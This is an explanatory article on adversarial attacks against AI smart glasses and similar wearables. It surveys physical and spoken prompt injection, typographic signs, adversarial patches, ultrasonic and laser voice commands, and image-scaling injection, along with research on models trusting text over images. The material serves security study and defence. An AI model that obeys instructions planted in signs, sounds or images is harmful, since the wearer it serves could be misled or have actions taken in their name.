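# Adversarial Attacks on AI Smart Glasses and Other Camera-and-Microphone Wearables

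## How AI glasses turn what they see and hear into an answer

AI smart glasses have a camera, microphones and small speakers in the frame, and some also have a display in the lens. They send pictures and sound to an AI model, usually through the wearer's phone, and return the model's reply. A wearer can look at a menu in a foreign language and ask what is in a dish, or ask the assistant to copy the date on a poster into a calendar. The AI model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and produces text. Newer VLMs also take in and produce speech.

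Much of what reaches that model comes from the surroundings, not from the wearer or the manufacturer. It includes shop signs, stickers, other people's conversations and sound from a loudspeaker on a station platform. In an adversarial attack on the glasses, someone arranges a sign or a sound in those surroundings to make the model give the wearer a false answer or do something the wearer never asked for. Other attackers target the phone app or the wireless link instead.

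Camera glasses existed before the AI models they now use. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, describe 2013–2020 as a first period of exploration, when devices such as Google Glass and Snap's Spectacles mostly recorded video, showed notifications or guided factory work. They define smart glasses by their inputs and outputs. The inputs are images from the wearer's viewpoint, speech and ambient sound, motion and location, cues such as gaze and hand position, and the wearer's taps and commands. The outputs are feedback, an updated memory of the situation and, in some systems, an action.

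### What is on sale in late 2026

Meta sells most of the world's AI glasses, in partnership with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. On 23 September 2026, Meta announced Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3, which has a 12-megapixel camera and six microphones and starts at $449, according to Financial Express' *Meta Connect 2026* (2026). It also announced Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which has no camera. Google and Samsung, Meta's new rivals, opened preorders for their Intelligent Eyewear on 12 November, with sales in Korea and the United States from 10 December and US prices from $395, according to The Korea Times' *Preorders open for Samsung, Google, Gentle Monster smart glasses* (2026).

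Chinese manufacturers offer more variety. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen products and the cloud model each one uses. The table includes eight of them, plus the two newest Western products.

| Glasses | Release | Camera | Display | Cloud model or assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta, first generation | September 2023 | 12 MP | none | Meta AI |
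| Rokid AI Glasses | November 2024 | 12 MP | both eyes | several models |
| RayNeo X3 Pro | May 2025 | 12 MP | both eyes | Qwen |
| Xiaomi AI Glasses | June 2025 | 12 MP | none | MiMo |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | September 2025 | 12 MP | one eye | Meta AI |
| INMO GO3 | November 2025 | 8 MP | both eyes | GLM |
| Qwen G1 | March 2026 | 12 MP | none | Qwen |
| Huawei AI Glasses | April 2026 | 12 MP | none | PanguLM |
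| Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 | announced September 2026 | 12 MP | none | Meta AI |
| Intelligent Eyewear (Google and Samsung) | 10 December 2026 | 12 MP | none | Gemini |

Glasses that draw images over the world count as extended reality (XR), the umbrella term for virtual, augmented and mixed reality. They are a small minority of the AI glasses people buy. In *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall*, published in May, Google said it would release what it calls audio glasses first and display glasses later.

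Meta's entries in the table may soon need revising. Its newer assistant, Muse, runs on the company's Muse Spark model and can send emails, book travel and make purchases. In September, Muse was available only in the United States. Meta was still "working on bringing Muse to our AI glasses", according to a company post quoted in The Indian Express' *Meta Connect 2026* (2026).

The number of pairs in use is harder to establish. The best manufacturer figure comes from EssilorLuxottica, which reported selling more than 7 million in 2025, after 2 million between October 2023 and February 2025. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026) adds these to get about 9 million, though the two periods seem to overlap by a few weeks. For the first half of 2026, only market researchers' estimates are available. Omdia estimates that all makers together shipped 4.2 million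 AI glasses, more than double the year before, with Meta above 80%, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1* (2026). Counterpoint Research estimates a larger rise, of 263%. It puts display-less models at 96% of shipments and Meta at 94% of those, or about 90% of the whole market, as Horne (2026) reports in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. The two firms evidently define the category differently, so their figures can't be added together. Revenue is an even poorer guide, because the 20% rise in wearables that EssilorLuxottica reported in October also covers its Nuance Audio line, as EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) points out.

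### One question, stage by stage

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a working assistant in enough detail to follow a question from start to finish. The assistant is an open-source research system that runs on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses and uses Google's Gemini as its model. Meta's and Google's own products may use different settings, but the data takes much the same route. A Google manager told Tom's Guide that video goes from the glasses to the phone and then to the cloud (*I asked Google how they're going to overcome the 'pervert glasses' backlash*, 2026). Samsung's *Inside the Engineering Behind Intelligent Eyewear* (2026) likewise describes a companion device that shares its processing with the phone.

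One VisionClaw user opened a coffee-shop fridge, looked at an unfamiliar yogurt and got back its brand and nutritional information. On commercial glasses, such a question would begin with a wake word or a tap on the frame. Running the main processor all day to listen for that word would drain the battery, so some designs let it sleep while a small low-power controller monitors the microphone for the wake word and the motion sensor for movement. The controller wakes the main chip when it detects either. Yuan and colleagues list the Xiaomi AI Glasses and the RayNeo V4 as two-chip products. In such a design, sound from before the wake word does not have to leave the frame. VisionClaw streams continuously once a session is open, without waiting for a wake word.

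The stream goes first to the phone, where a companion app pairs with the glasses and relays their data to the cloud. Meta supplies a companion app and also offers outside developers a toolkit that delivers the camera and microphone feeds to their own apps. VisionClaw's app uses this toolkit and relays the data itself.

The camera delivers 24 frames a second, but the app sends the model only about one of them, compressed as a JPEG at 50% quality. This saves bandwidth and reduces the fees that Google charges for model access. If a sign stays in view for three seconds, the model therefore receives about three of the 72 frames that show it.

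Any of those three may be too blurred to read, because the wearer's head moves. JPEG compression also saves space by rounding off fine detail first, so a headline survives where small print does not. VisionClaw had this trouble with printed receipts, and only 58% of its attempts to turn one into a correct note succeeded. An attacker who wants the model to read something faces the same limits but can choose large type.

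The app discards less of the sound than of the pictures. It keeps only one picture in 24, but it sends sound without gaps, in consecutive chunks of 100 milliseconds. It first resamples the microphone signal to a single channel at 16,000 samples a second. That rate can represent frequencies only up to 8 kHz, which is ample for understanding speech. The reduction to one channel matters more here, because it removes the small differences between the signals from the five or six microphones on Meta's glasses, which indicate the direction a voice came from.

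The phone sends the data to Google's servers over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions. The app's first message names the model and includes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. VisionClaw's prompt tells Gemini that it is an assistant with access to the wearer's view and nearby sounds, and that it should take both into account. The app then streams audio chunks and JPEG frames over the same connection until the session ends.

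Many voice assistants convert speech to text for a language model, then convert its written reply to speech. Liu and colleagues tried this first but dropped it because it felt noticeably different to use. The Gemini model they chose instead processes raw audio directly, an approach called native audio. This is faster and preserves tone and emphasis, which a transcript loses. VisionClaw also sends whole images to the model. It has no separate optical character recognition (OCR) step to convert text in an image into machine-readable text, so any reading happens inside the model.

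Gemini then returns speech at 24,000 samples a second, and the phone app plays it in order. Glasses with a display can also show the reply. If the request calls for more than an answer, the model issues a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something such as send a message or buy an item. VisionClaw passes the tool call to a separate agent program. The median wait from request to response was 12.2 seconds across all uses and 8.4 seconds when there was no tool call. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers some 17 metres in 12 seconds, so the wearer may be well past the sign that caused a strange answer by the time the answer arrives.

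### On request or always on

A device is always-on if it senses or streams continuously during a session, and on-request if it queries the model only when the wearer asks something. Google's glasses lean towards on-request. The Tom's Guide reviewer was somewhat frustrated that he had to tell Gemini explicitly to use the camera unless his wish was very clear. Google designed the glasses this way to protect privacy, so that they don't stream to the cloud when the wearer doesn't want them to.

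Capturing only on request also restricts attackers, because a sign matters only if it is in view around the moment of a question. On an always-on device, a sign can enter the model's input at any point in the session and still be there later. One VisionClaw user asked about a printed paper without noticing that it had moved out of view, and the system completed the task from frames it had received earlier. Another, partway through a casual conversation, said "save this conversation to memory", which worked because the audio had already been streaming. These features are useful, but they also mean that words the wearer passed several minutes ago can affect the answer to a question about something else. VisionClaw's median session lasted 16 minutes, or about 960 frames at its sampling rate, though how long each frame influences the model depends on how much of the session the model retains.

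Continuous sensing is often confused with acting unprompted. All 555 interactions that Liu and colleagues logged in daily use began with a spoken request. Zhang and colleagues sort such abilities into six levels: capture, reactive perception, contextual assistance, persistent state, governed action and, at the top, coupling to robots or other physical systems. A product can rank above the lowest level and still wait for the wearer to speak first. Muse, as Meta describes it, falls somewhere between responding to requests and acting unprompted. The wearer makes a request by name, and the agent then works in the background and checks back when it has finished.

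Pendants, pins and other small wearables pose the same problem, but their sensors sit in different places. A camera on the chest points where the body faces, and a device without a camera is exposed only to sound. The closest example of a new product of this type is Meta's Muse Charm, a pocket-sized device that combines Muse with a real-time voice model. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta was aiming to release it for the December holiday season, and Financial Express noted that the company had not given a price or full specifications. Zhang and colleagues treat other wearables as related to glasses but do not take results from them as direct evidence about glasses. That caution seems right for attacks too, because microphone placement and camera angle differ so much.

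### Why the model cannot tell who wrote what

Prompt injection means placing instructions in data that a model processes, so that the model follows them instead of its user's request. It is an old problem for chatbots that read web pages and email. Glasses make it worse in one specific way, which the formula that Zhang and colleagues give for the whole system helps to show:

$$(y_t,\; s_{t+1},\; \alpha_t) = F_\theta(o_{t-\tau:t},\; s_t,\; q_t;\; B)$$

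Here $o$ is the recent stream of observations, $s$ the stored context and memory, $q$ the wearer's intent, and $B$ the limits that weight, power and network impose. The function $F_\theta$, which includes the AI model, turns these into feedback $y$, updated context $s_{t+1}$ and possibly an action $\alpha$. Although $q$ is a separate input in the formula, no sensor on the glasses measures it, so the system has to infer it, mostly from the audio. Zhang and colleagues define the audio term as speech and ambient sound together.

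A chatbot receives its user's typed words in a separate field. VisionClaw has separate slots for the developer's system prompt and the results of tool calls, but not for the wearer's question. The question arrives as 100-millisecond chunks of sound, interleaved with pictures, on the same channel as the voice of anyone standing nearby.

The separation weakens further inside the model. Models of this kind convert words, image patches and slices of sound into one sequence of numerical units and compute a reply from all of it. Developers train them to give more weight to the system prompt and the user than to other material, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the computation enforces. An instruction on a poster influences the reply through the same computation as the wearer's question.

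For sound, the glasses can partly make up for the missing mark. Google's have four microphones, according to Engadget's *Google really needs you to know it cares about smart glasses privacy*, and use beam-forming, in which software combines the microphone signals so that sound from the direction of the wearer's mouth adds up while sound from elsewhere partly cancels. This makes a bystander quieter, but it does not label the bystander's words, and a loud enough voice may still get through. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, classes the voice focus as a design intention and advises readers to test it before relying on it. A native-audio model could in principle also use the sound of each voice to help tell speakers apart.

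Pictures offer nothing comparable. The wearer's own shopping list and a note that a stranger has taped to the shelf both reach the model as writing. Makers can't tell the model to ignore writing, because reading it is a large part of why people buy the glasses. One VisionClaw user looked at a hotel's welcome sheet and said "save this hotel info". The model saved the Wi-Fi password and breakfast hours, which required it to rely on what the sheet said.

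### Four attackers

An attacker can alter the scene with a printer and some tape, without touching the device or needing to know who will walk past. A sign with readable words that mislead the model, whether a false label or an instruction, is a typographic attack. If the words are instructions and the camera captures them in the real scene, it is also a physical prompt injection. An attacker can instead use an adversarial perturbation, a pattern computed to change the model's output that is often meaningless or invisible to people. Frame sampling and JPEG compression on the phone degrade the fine detail that such patterns tend to depend on, but large plain lettering survives both.

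A spoken prompt injection is an instruction that reaches the device's microphones from someone other than the wearer. It can come from a passer-by or a nearby loudspeaker, and it needs no line of sight. The source must be close or loud enough to overcome the beam-forming, and on an on-request device the instruction must be spoken while the microphones are feeding the model. The pipeline passes on a spoken sentence whole, whereas it samples a sign only about once a second. However, the wearer will usually hear the sentence and be warned by it, but may not notice a sign at the edge of view.

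A malicious app is in a much stronger position. The app in VisionClaw, an honest program, receives the raw camera and microphone feeds, chooses which frames to forward, writes the system prompt and handles every reply. A dishonest app could use the same access to harm the wearer. On Google's glasses, apps must ask permission to use the camera and the wearer can withdraw it, according to Tom's Guide's *Google and Samsung's AI glasses just launched starting at $449*. That permission doesn't limit what an app does with the pictures it receives. A library, a package of ready-made code that a developer takes from someone else, poses the same danger because it generally runs with all the permissions of the app that uses it.

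The last attacker compromises the glasses themselves, or the radio link between glasses and phone. This takes more skill, and often physical proximity or an unpatched flaw, but success can let the attacker read or replace all the data that passes through. Much of the security work that manufacturers have published addresses this kind of attack. Google encrypts data on the glasses and on its way to the phone or cloud. It has also promised to bring Private AI Compute, its sealed cloud environment, to the glasses, though Pogorelec notes that it had not arrived by November. Meta announced Private Processing, which it designed to run AI functions without access to the user's data. None of these measures stops an attacker who holds up a sign, because the glasses encrypt the image of the sign along with the rest of the scene, and the cloud decrypts it for the model.

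Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the output meets the attacker's stated goal. An ASR of 80% could mean that a sign got the model to mention its text in 80% of trials, or that it made the model obey, which is a much stronger result. A white-box attack uses the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attack works without them, which is the realistic case for a stranger attacking Gemini or Meta AI. Defences also need to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, because a filter can more easily stop signs that were written before it existed.

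## Attacks on cameras and microphones before language models, 2013–2022

In 2013, Marc Rogers of the security firm Lookout found that a QR code could change the network settings of Google Glass if the wearer happened to photograph it. Google used QR codes to set up the device because its interface was limited. For example, a code could hold the details of a Wi-Fi network, which Glass would then join. The Hacker News' *Hacking Google Glass QR Code* (2013) explains that the software processed any QR code in any photograph without the wearer's permission.

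Rogers and his colleagues made their own malicious QR codes. When a wearer photographed one, Glass silently joined a Wi-Fi access point that Lookout controlled. Lookout could then watch the device's web requests and the images it uploaded to the cloud, according to a company post quoted by Fierce Network. Lookout could also send Glass to a web page that exploited a known flaw in Android 4.0.4, apparently gaining control of the whole device.

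SC Magazine reported that Lookout told Google about the flaw on 16 May and that Google fixed it before the findings were published, when Glass was not yet on public sale. INCIBE's *CVE-2013-4872* (2013), an entry in a public register of software flaws, rates its severity as medium (6.9 out of 10) and files it under permissions and access control. The category is right because Glass decoded the image correctly but treated a picture of whatever was in front of the wearer as a settings command entered by the wearer.

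From software version XE6, Glass acted on a QR code only when the wearer asked it to. A wearer who deliberately scanned a hostile code would presumably still have joined the wrong network, but a code in the background of a photo no longer had any effect. The fix was easy because QR scanning is a separate function that Google could leave off until the wearer wanted it, whereas a VLM's ability to read text can't be switched off in the same way.

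### Patterns computed to fool a classifier

Lookout's codes were valid messages in a format Glass was built to read. An adversarial perturbation instead exploits the arithmetic a neural network uses to compute its answer, and contains no message.

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and gives a probability $P(y \mid x)$ to each label $y$ on a fixed list. An attacker with a copy of the model picks a wrong label $y_t$ and looks for an altered image $x'$ that makes it as likely as possible:

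$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

The image has $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the altered image may be from the original. The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. With $p = \infty$, each value must change by less than $\epsilon$. Training a network adjusts its parameters step by step to make the right labels more likely. The attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels, using the model's gradients to determine whether to increase or decrease each value. This is a white-box attack because computing those gradients requires access to the parameters.

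Patterns made this way worked well in image files and badly in front of a camera. Printed examples could fool a classifier through a phone camera held roughly square to the page, but a change of angle or lighting often destroyed the effect, and some researchers doubted that real systems were at risk. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered them with a method called expectation over transformation. It optimises the pattern for the average of many views:

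$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here $T$ is a collection of random transformations $t$, such as rotation and changes in distance, brightness and camera noise. The function $d$ measures the visible difference between the altered and original object, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise it. At each step the program draws a new batch of random views, computes how the pattern should change to do better in each, and makes the change that helps most on average. For a solid object, $t$ renders a 3D model from a random viewpoint, and the program alters only its surface colours. The team also simulated the colour errors of a 3D printer.

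Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, then a standard classifier. In simulation, it gave 1,000 altered flat images the attacker's label in an average of 96.4% of random views, and 200 altered 3D objects in 83.4%, with wide variation between objects. They then printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. It labelled the turtle correctly in 2% and the baseball in 10%.

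A change of viewpoint is therefore a weak defence. It does make the attack easier to notice, because a pattern that has to work across a wider range of views generally needs a larger change to the object. An attacker could in principle add the head movement and JPEG compression of a pair of glasses to $T$, but the pattern would probably have to be even more conspicuous.

### Patches and road signs

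In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues used a conspicuous pattern instead of a hidden one. They computed a garish sticker designed to make a classifier report "toaster" whatever else was in the picture. They optimised it across random background photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so the attacker didn't need to know anything about the scene. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but reported a toaster with 99% confidence once the sticker was placed beside the banana.

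The researchers trained one version of the patch on five classifiers at once. For a black-box test, they trained a patch on four classifiers and used it against the fifth. The attack still worked but needed a larger patch. They also tried a printed patch on a phone app they hadn't trained on, and it had some effect only if it filled a significant part of the image. They suspect that patches succeed because a classifier must give one label to a whole scene, and so learns to pick out the most salient object. If so, a system that lists every object in view would still list the other objects, along with a toaster.

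Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered stop signs so that a classifier would classify them as speed limit signs. They optimised the pattern using real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, and confined it to patches that a passer-by might take for graffiti. They tested two classifiers. One was trained on 17 common American signs, and the other on a German set in which American stop signs replaced the German ones. They photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away, then filmed some of the signs from a car moving at up to 20 mph.

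| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Read as the chosen speed limit, stationary camera | Same, from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of a subtly altered sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers, abstract | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti lettering | American | 66.7% | no result given |
| Black and white stickers, abstract | German | 80% | 87.5% |

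These figures come from tests that somewhat favored the attack. The team had full access to both classifiers, which it had built itself, and cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With looser, partly random cropping, the abstract stickers' success rate fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one.

A car also has to find the sign before it can classify it. It does this with an object detector, software that examines the whole frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that the altered signs did not work on standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had only claimed to fool classifiers, and reported that an improved version of their method did fool a detector called YOLO.

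*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) moved the pattern from the object to the camera lens, using a sticker of dots. The attacker no longer has to alter every object, but on glasses they would need physical access to the frame, and the wearer might remove the sticker when cleaning the lens.

### A handwritten label

By 2021 an attacker could fool an image classifier with handwritten words. CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with text, can classify a picture without a built-in list of labels. The user types some candidate labels, CLIP converts the picture and each label into a list of numbers, and it picks the label whose numbers are closest to the picture's. While developing CLIP, Alec Radford noticed that it was learning to read and was using the words in pictures to classify them. He suggested using words to attack it, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial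 Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021).

The best-known example is a picture of an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod". The Decoder reported that CLIP classified it as an iPod. CLIP also classified a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs were placed over the picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also shows a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave that image a 95.5% probability of being an iPod and a 0.2% probability of being a meerkat.

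OpenAI attributed this to the model's level of abstraction. Single units inside CLIP respond to both an object and symbols of it, so a written name can stand in for the object. Later work supports the idea that these units matter. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, used text descriptions of what each unit does to generate adversarial images automatically.

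How badly CLIP misunderstood the apple is debatable, because the test made it choose one label from a list that had no entry for an apple with a note on it. "iPod" is not an absurd description of a picture containing that word, and CLIP may have registered the fruit too. Even so, software that acts on the top label would treat the apple as an iPod. The attack needed no access to the model and no computation, but the note could only name something. Attacks that put instructions in images became possible only with later models that could follow them.

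### Speech hidden in ultrasound

Voice assistants raised a different problem for attackers, because the owner can hear a spoken command. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, got around this by shifting speech to frequencies above 20 kHz, beyond human hearing. A microphone should ignore such sound, and a filter behind it should remove whatever gets through. But microphones are slightly non-linear, which means that their output is not exactly proportional to their input:

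$$s_{\text{out}}(t) = A\,s_{\text{in}}(t) + B\,s_{\text{in}}^2(t)$$

The attacker takes a recorded command $m(t)$ and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency $f_c$, so that $s_{\text{in}}(t) = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t)$. Squaring a cosine gives a constant plus a cosine of twice the frequency. The squared term therefore contains

$$\tfrac{B}{2}\,(1 + m(t))^2 = \tfrac{B}{2} + B\,m(t) + \tfrac{B}{2}\,m^2(t)$$

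with no ultrasonic tone attached. The middle part is the original speech, and the last part is some distortion. The filter then strips out the ultrasound and leaves the command behind. Later processing can't help much either. By the time a phone app such as VisionClaw's resamples the sound, the microphone would already have made the conversion.

The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 device models tested, which used seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. Its range depended mostly on the microphone hardware and varied from 2 cm for an iPhone 6 Plus to 175 cm for an iPhone 4s. Another 2017 paper, *Inaudible Voice Commands*, reports success rates of 100% against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

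The closest device to glasses in the DolphinAttack tests was an Apple Watch. With laboratory equipment in an office, it accepted commands from 111 cm and woke from 164 cm. A portable transmitter built around a phone reached 27 cm. The watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time at office noise levels, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. An attacker can't simply raise the power, because the loudspeaker is also non-linear and begins to produce the command as audible sound. Researchers have since tried ultrasonic carriers on audio agents.

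In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang and colleagues recommended microphones that suppress ultrasound, and noted that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted the attack well. They also trained a simple classifier to tell commands sent by ultrasound from ordinary recordings. It made no mistakes, but they tested it on only 14 samples, all of the phrase "Hey Siri".

### Speech carried by a laser

A microphone can also respond to light as if it were sound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at the microphone opening of a device and varied the beam's brightness to follow the sound wave of a spoken command. The microphone produced a matching electrical signal. When the researchers opened a microphone, they found that light acted directly on its chip. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped that effect, but light on the diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally moves with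 sound, still produced a signal. They suspect that the beam makes the diaphragm vibrate.

The researchers tested 17 devices and counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised every test command three times in a row. A 5-milliwatt beam, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Phones were harder to control. At 60 milliwatts, the range was 10 metres for an iPhone XR and 5 metres for two Android phones. In a more realistic trial, the researchers controlled a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill from a bell tower 75 metres away, through closed double glazing.

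The laser attacks required a clear line of sight and a stationary target. For long distances the team used a telephoto lens on a geared tripod, and in the corridor tests the target was also on a tripod. Sugawara and colleagues did not test glasses, and hitting a tiny microphone opening on glasses worn by someone walking down a street would be far harder than hitting a smart speaker. Glasses with several microphones could also detect an attack by comparing the microphones' signals, because the beam struck only one microphone. No tested device made this comparison. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) proposes another check, based on artefacts that the laser leaves in the signal.

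Voice recognition gave limited protection. Phones checked the speaker's voice only on the wake word, and the team found a synthetic voice that passed this check on all four phones and tablets the team tested. The smart speakers blocked unfamiliar voices from making purchases but let them unlock doors.

### Assumptions that later systems removed

The printed turtle and the road-sign stickers required access to the target model's parameters. Attackers usually have only black-box access to commercial AI glasses, which probably makes computed patterns harder to use against them. Attacks that use written words don't require the parameters, as the note on the apple had already shown.

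The old classifiers also chose from a fixed set of labels, so the worst result was a wrong label. An attacker who targets a VLM that writes free text and issues tool calls can aim for a false warning, a web link or a message in the wearer's name.

Audio attacks had to produce a command the assistant knew, and researchers counted only exact transcriptions as successes. A language model can often work out what a garbled or reworded sentence means, so old recognition rates may understate what a noisy injection could do now. The attacker also had to supply the wake word, sometimes in a voice close enough to the owner's to be accepted. The wake word is unnecessary in an always-on session because the wearer has already opened the microphone.

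## From instructions hidden in images to instructions on printed signs, 2023–2025

By 2023, developers were connecting image and sound encoders to language models that follow instructions. An attacker could now give the model written instructions, whereas the note on the apple had only named an object.

This kind of attack began with text, when *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves instructions in material the model is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, without ever prompting the model directly. The model reads the instructions when someone else's request leads it to retrieve that material. The paper demonstrated the attack on test applications and on Bing Chat, which was Microsoft's search assistant at the time. It attributed the vulnerability to applications that feed a language model whatever they retrieve and also let it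 call outside software.

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) extended indirect prompt injection to images and audio recordings, and demonstrated it on two open-source models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. It also noted that cutting a model off from the internet doesn't protect it, because a user can unknowingly give it a malicious image. A person wearing AI glasses can do this by looking at such an image and asking a question.

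### Three ways to put an instruction in a picture

The attacks on LLaVA and PandaGPT used optimised pixels and sound samples. The method is much the same as the one used against older classifiers, except that the attacker adjusts the picture until the model's most likely reply is a whole sentence of the attacker's choosing. In one version, the reply contains an instruction, which stays in the conversation and steers later answers. The attacker needs the model's parameters or a similar model, though an attack built on a similar model may not work on the target.

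These proofs of concept used digital files, and precise pixel values are hard to preserve through a printer and a camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about readable signs, but for comparison the team used full access to a version of LLaVA to compute a pixel patch meant to make a drone choose a dangerous rooftop for an emergency landing. Even before printing, the patch succeeded only 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image. To reach 40%, it had to cover 64% of the image, which is impractical for a real sign. This was one attempt by a team promoting a different attack, so better patches may well exist.

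Another attack hides text that appears only after software shrinks the image, as many systems do with large pictures before passing them to the model. Shrinking a photograph to a quarter of its width and height leaves one pixel for every 16, and the simplest shrinking method keeps one of the 16 and discards the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels the software keeps can set those to spell out an instruction and leave the others almost unchanged. Smoother methods blend several neighbouring pixels, which makes the attacker's calculation harder but not impossible. The attacker needs to know or guess the shrinking method and the image sizes, but not the model's parameters.

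The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this against commercial AI systems in 2025, using image files. The demonstration doesn't show that the attack works through a physical camera, where it would probably be less reliable. An attacker can set every pixel exactly in a file, but when a camera captures a printed sheet, the lens spreads each dot over several pixels of the sensor, and the alignment changes whenever the wearer moves. JPEG compression then alters the values again. The method therefore seems more dangerous in uploaded pictures than on signs that a wearer walks past.

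An attacker who uses readable text doesn't need to know the model's parameters or the processing steps, only that the model can read. The text also survives printing and recapture as long as the letters remain legible. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at Cisco measured roughly how legible the letters have to be. They drew 1,000 harmful requests as black text on 1,024-pixel white squares and gave them to four models. At a font size of 6 pixels, the models gave harmful help for between 0.3% and 24% of the requests. Success rose steeply up to 10 pixels, or about 1% of the image height, and then levelled off.

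Blur and rotation also made the attacks less successful, though not equally for every model. Heavy blur cut the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 16.4% to 0.7%. Turning the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate on three of the models but had little effect on GPT-4o, where it fell from 7.7% to 6.1%. The images never passed through a camera, and the test measured whether a model would answer a forbidden request, not whether a sign could override a user's question. The legibility threshold is therefore more useful than the success rates for understanding attacks on glasses.

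### Why a model may follow the words and not the picture

Reading a sign doesn't oblige a model to believe it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested what happens when text and picture disagree. They gave ten VLMs a picture, a question about it and a short passage that supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned the models that the passage might contain errors. The researchers also recorded each model's answer from the picture alone and from the passage alone, and kept the cases where those two answers differed. From these they calculated a text preference ratio:

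$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{txt}}$ is the share of cases in which the model, given both, repeated its text-only answer, and $p_{\text{img}}$ is the share in which it repeated its picture-only answer. These are some of the results on everyday questions about photographs:

| Model | Accuracy, picture only | Accuracy with misleading text | Text preference ratio |
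|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

VLMs vary widely in how much they trust text. Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy, while the smallest LLaVA model lost most of its accuracy. A larger language model helped somewhat within the LLaVA family. Asking a model to focus on the image did very little. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the average text preference was 16.8% when the prompt favoured the text and 14.2% when it favoured the image.

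Models also relied more on the text when their confidence was low for the image and high for the text. This is a problem for glasses because a blurred or dim frame may still contain one large, clear sign. Placing the text before the image made the bias worse in Phi-3.5, the only model tested for this. Text was more distracting when it seemed relevant to the question.

Deng and colleagues think the cause may be an imbalance in training. Developers usually build a VLM on a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Suppose that training uses $N$ examples of pure text and $M$ examples that combine text with images, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ stand for the error that comes from learning one kind of data alongside the other. Under the team's assumptions, the limit on the model's expected error contains these terms:

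$$\text{pure text: } \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} \qquad\qquad \text{text with images: } \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$$

When $N$ is much larger than $M$, the text term is close to zero and the image term is close to its maximum. The model may therefore handle text more reliably than images, and come to give it more weight. But the formula only sets an upper limit on the errors, so it doesn't prove that a model will follow the text when the text and image conflict.

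A training experiment gives the idea some support. The team trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B further on only 1,000 examples, which included misleading, helpful and irrelevant passages. Its accuracy with misleading text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy on pictures alone fell by about two percentage points. So training can at least partly correct the bias.

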